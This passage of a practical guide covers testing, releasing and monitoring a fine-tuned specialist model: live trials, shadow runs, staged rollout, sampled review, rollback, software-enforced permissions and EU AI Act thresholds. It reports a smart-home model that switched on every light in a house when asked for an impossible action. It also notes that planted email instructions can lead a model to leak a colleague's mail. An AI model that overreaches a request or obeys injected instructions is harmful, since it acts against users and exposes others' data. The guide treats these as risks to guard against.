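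Separate scores also showed where the company could save money. Controlling devices accounted for 81% of the cost of using Sonnet for everything, because each prompt listed every device on the site. A local model did that job well. Using Sonnet for planning and code and the best local model for each of the other jobs cut the hosted cost by 82% and lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 93.9%. The 93.9% may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the local models based on the same cases they used for the score.

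### What the live trial added

Kasnesis and colleagues then tested the running system on 46 requests in each of three configurations. A person checked whether the system did the right thing, changed nothing else, and gave a true reply. The system succeeded on 40 requests and cost $2.47 when it used hosted models for everything. It succeeded on 39 and cost $0.70 when it used them only for planning and code, and succeeded on 36 when it used only local models.

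Moving device control to a local model lowered the score on direct commands from 25 of 26 to 24. Kasnesis and colleagues point out that this drop of about four percentage points matches their offline tests. But the difference is a single command, so the result would have fitted a prediction of no drop or of an eight-point drop almost as well.

The failures that the offline tests missed are more informative. Some generated programs requested recent sensor readings from the system but always received an empty list, so any program that counted or averaged them got zero. The offline coding test had only checked that the code compiled and defined the right functions. Another program couldn't reach the language model it needed. Several requests never reached the code-writing model because the system had a ready-made program for them.

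The hosted configuration's model had never acted on an impossible request offline, but the configuration acted on one in the live trial. Asked to turn on the living-room lights when the door opened, it switched on every light in the house. The other configurations correctly replied that there was no door sensor.

One person judged all the results and knew which configuration had produced them, and the trial covered only one site. The trial is still a good example for a small company to follow, because the 46 requests took little effort and revealed faults that no larger set of offline cases would have found.

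### Running the model unseen

Next, the company can send live requests to the specialist while users still see only the current system's answers. At 10,000 searches a day, a week of this produces 70,000 pairs of answers. If a host charges 0.13 cents a search, as in the late-2026 example, the week costs about $91.

People only need to read a sample of the searches. Most of the sample should be searches where the two systems disagree, but it should also include some where they agree, because both may be wrong. Any tool call from the specialist model that would send or change something has to go to a recorder instead of the real tool.

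This method works better for single questions than for conversations. The customer is replying to the current system, so once the specialist would have asked something different, the comparison no longer shows how the specialist's conversation would have gone. The method also can't show whether users would have noticed the specialist's mistakes.

### Releasing it to a few users

The company can answer those questions with a limited release, but this exposes some users to the model's mistakes. It should choose these users at random, since volunteers may ask easier questions. It should then compare them with the remaining users over the same days.

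The size of the release determines how quickly rare failures appear. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 searches, the company needs about 3,000 searches. A release to 1% of traffic would take 30 days to reach that number, and a release to 5% would take 6 days. The smaller release is worth the wait if a single failure is expensive.

The company should set the end date of the comparison in advance. If it checks every day and stops as soon as the specialist is ahead, it will sometimes stop on a lead that is due to chance. It should still stop early if serious harm occurs.

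Intercom used a similar sequence for rented models in 2025, according to OpenAI, which supplied them. Intercom tested each new model on transcripts of real support conversations, then ran live trials that compared resolution rates and customer satisfaction. This let it replace GPT-4 with GPT-4.1 within days. Its agent was already resolving millions of queries a month, so a small company's trials would probably take longer.

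### Random review and alarms

After the full release, somebody should keep grading a random sample of the specialist's work, including requests it declined or handed over. Complaints can miss errors, because a user who receives a plausible but wrong date may never find out.

A small sample detects only large changes. Suppose a reviewer grades 100 searches a week, the normal error rate is 4%, and nine errors in a week trigger an alarm. About 2% of weeks would produce a false alarm. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the alarm would go off in about 40% of weeks, so the company would typically take two or three weeks to notice. At 10,000 searches a day, the model would have made several thousand extra mistakes by then. Grading 350 searches a week would usually reveal the same change in the first week.

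Software can monitor the inputs at lower cost. It can record the language and length of each request, the types of document, how often a tool fails, and the number of turns, declined requests and handovers. If Portuguese messages rise from 1% of traffic to 6% in a day, the company can send them to the general model until it has tested the specialist model on them.

Alarms that monitor inputs can't catch every fault. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, customers' messages stay the same but the correct answers change. The company should therefore rerun its tests whenever it changes a policy, a prompt, a tool or the software around the model, even if the weights haven't changed.

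### Going back to the old system

The company should keep the system that the specialist replaced ready to use again, with the same prompt and tools. Removing a LoRA adapter restores the base model, which may be much worse at the task than the old system. If the old system is a rented model, the provider may retire that version, and the company will need to test a replacement before then.

Somebody must have the authority to switch back to the previous model without calling a meeting, and clear rules for when to do it. One leaked email might be enough reason to switch, while a slightly higher rate of wrong dates might justify a week of investigation. The company should practise the switch before release. Switching back won't recall an email or reverse a refund, so the software also needs to record every action the specialist takes.

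### When permissions work better than another test

Tests estimate how often a model fails on cases like the ones the company chose. They can't cover requests nobody has thought of. The $3/n$ rule also doesn't apply to an attacker, who can keep rewriting an email until one version works, so a model that ignored 300 planted instructions in testing may still follow a new one.

For example, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a leak to show that the leak in the first table probably happens no more than once in 10,000 searches. If the search tool can open only the mailbox of the user who is asking, the model can't use it to leak a colleague's email. The specialist's errors would then cost $280 per 10,000 searches, less than half the current system's $600.

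The software has to enforce such a limit, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. If the software allows at most 20 automatic refunds a day, of up to $50 each, wrong refunds can't cost more than $1,000 a day. A limit like this is usually better than another test when an error would be very expensive and the company can state exactly what the model should never do.

A badly chosen limit on a model's actions may prevent very few mistakes. Kasnesis and colleagues considered allowing the model to name only devices that exist at the site. The nine models had made 70 device calls on impossible requests, and the restriction would have allowed 53 of them (76%) because they named a real device, though not the one the user meant. Requiring the user to confirm before a door unlocks would prevent the most serious of these calls.

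Permissions also don't guarantee correct answers. A model restricted to the right mailbox can still misread a date, and the company needs tests to find out how often that happens.

### When EU law treats the company as a provider

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained the model and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses a third as much computation as the original model's training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model that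 the law classes as a systemic risk.

A training run like ART·E's is far below this. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, or $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ a day. Reaching even the lower fallback threshold would take one H100 about 390 days at full speed.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

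Separate rules apply to how a company uses a model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. A specialist model that sorts CVs can therefore fall under the high-risk rules, however short its training was.
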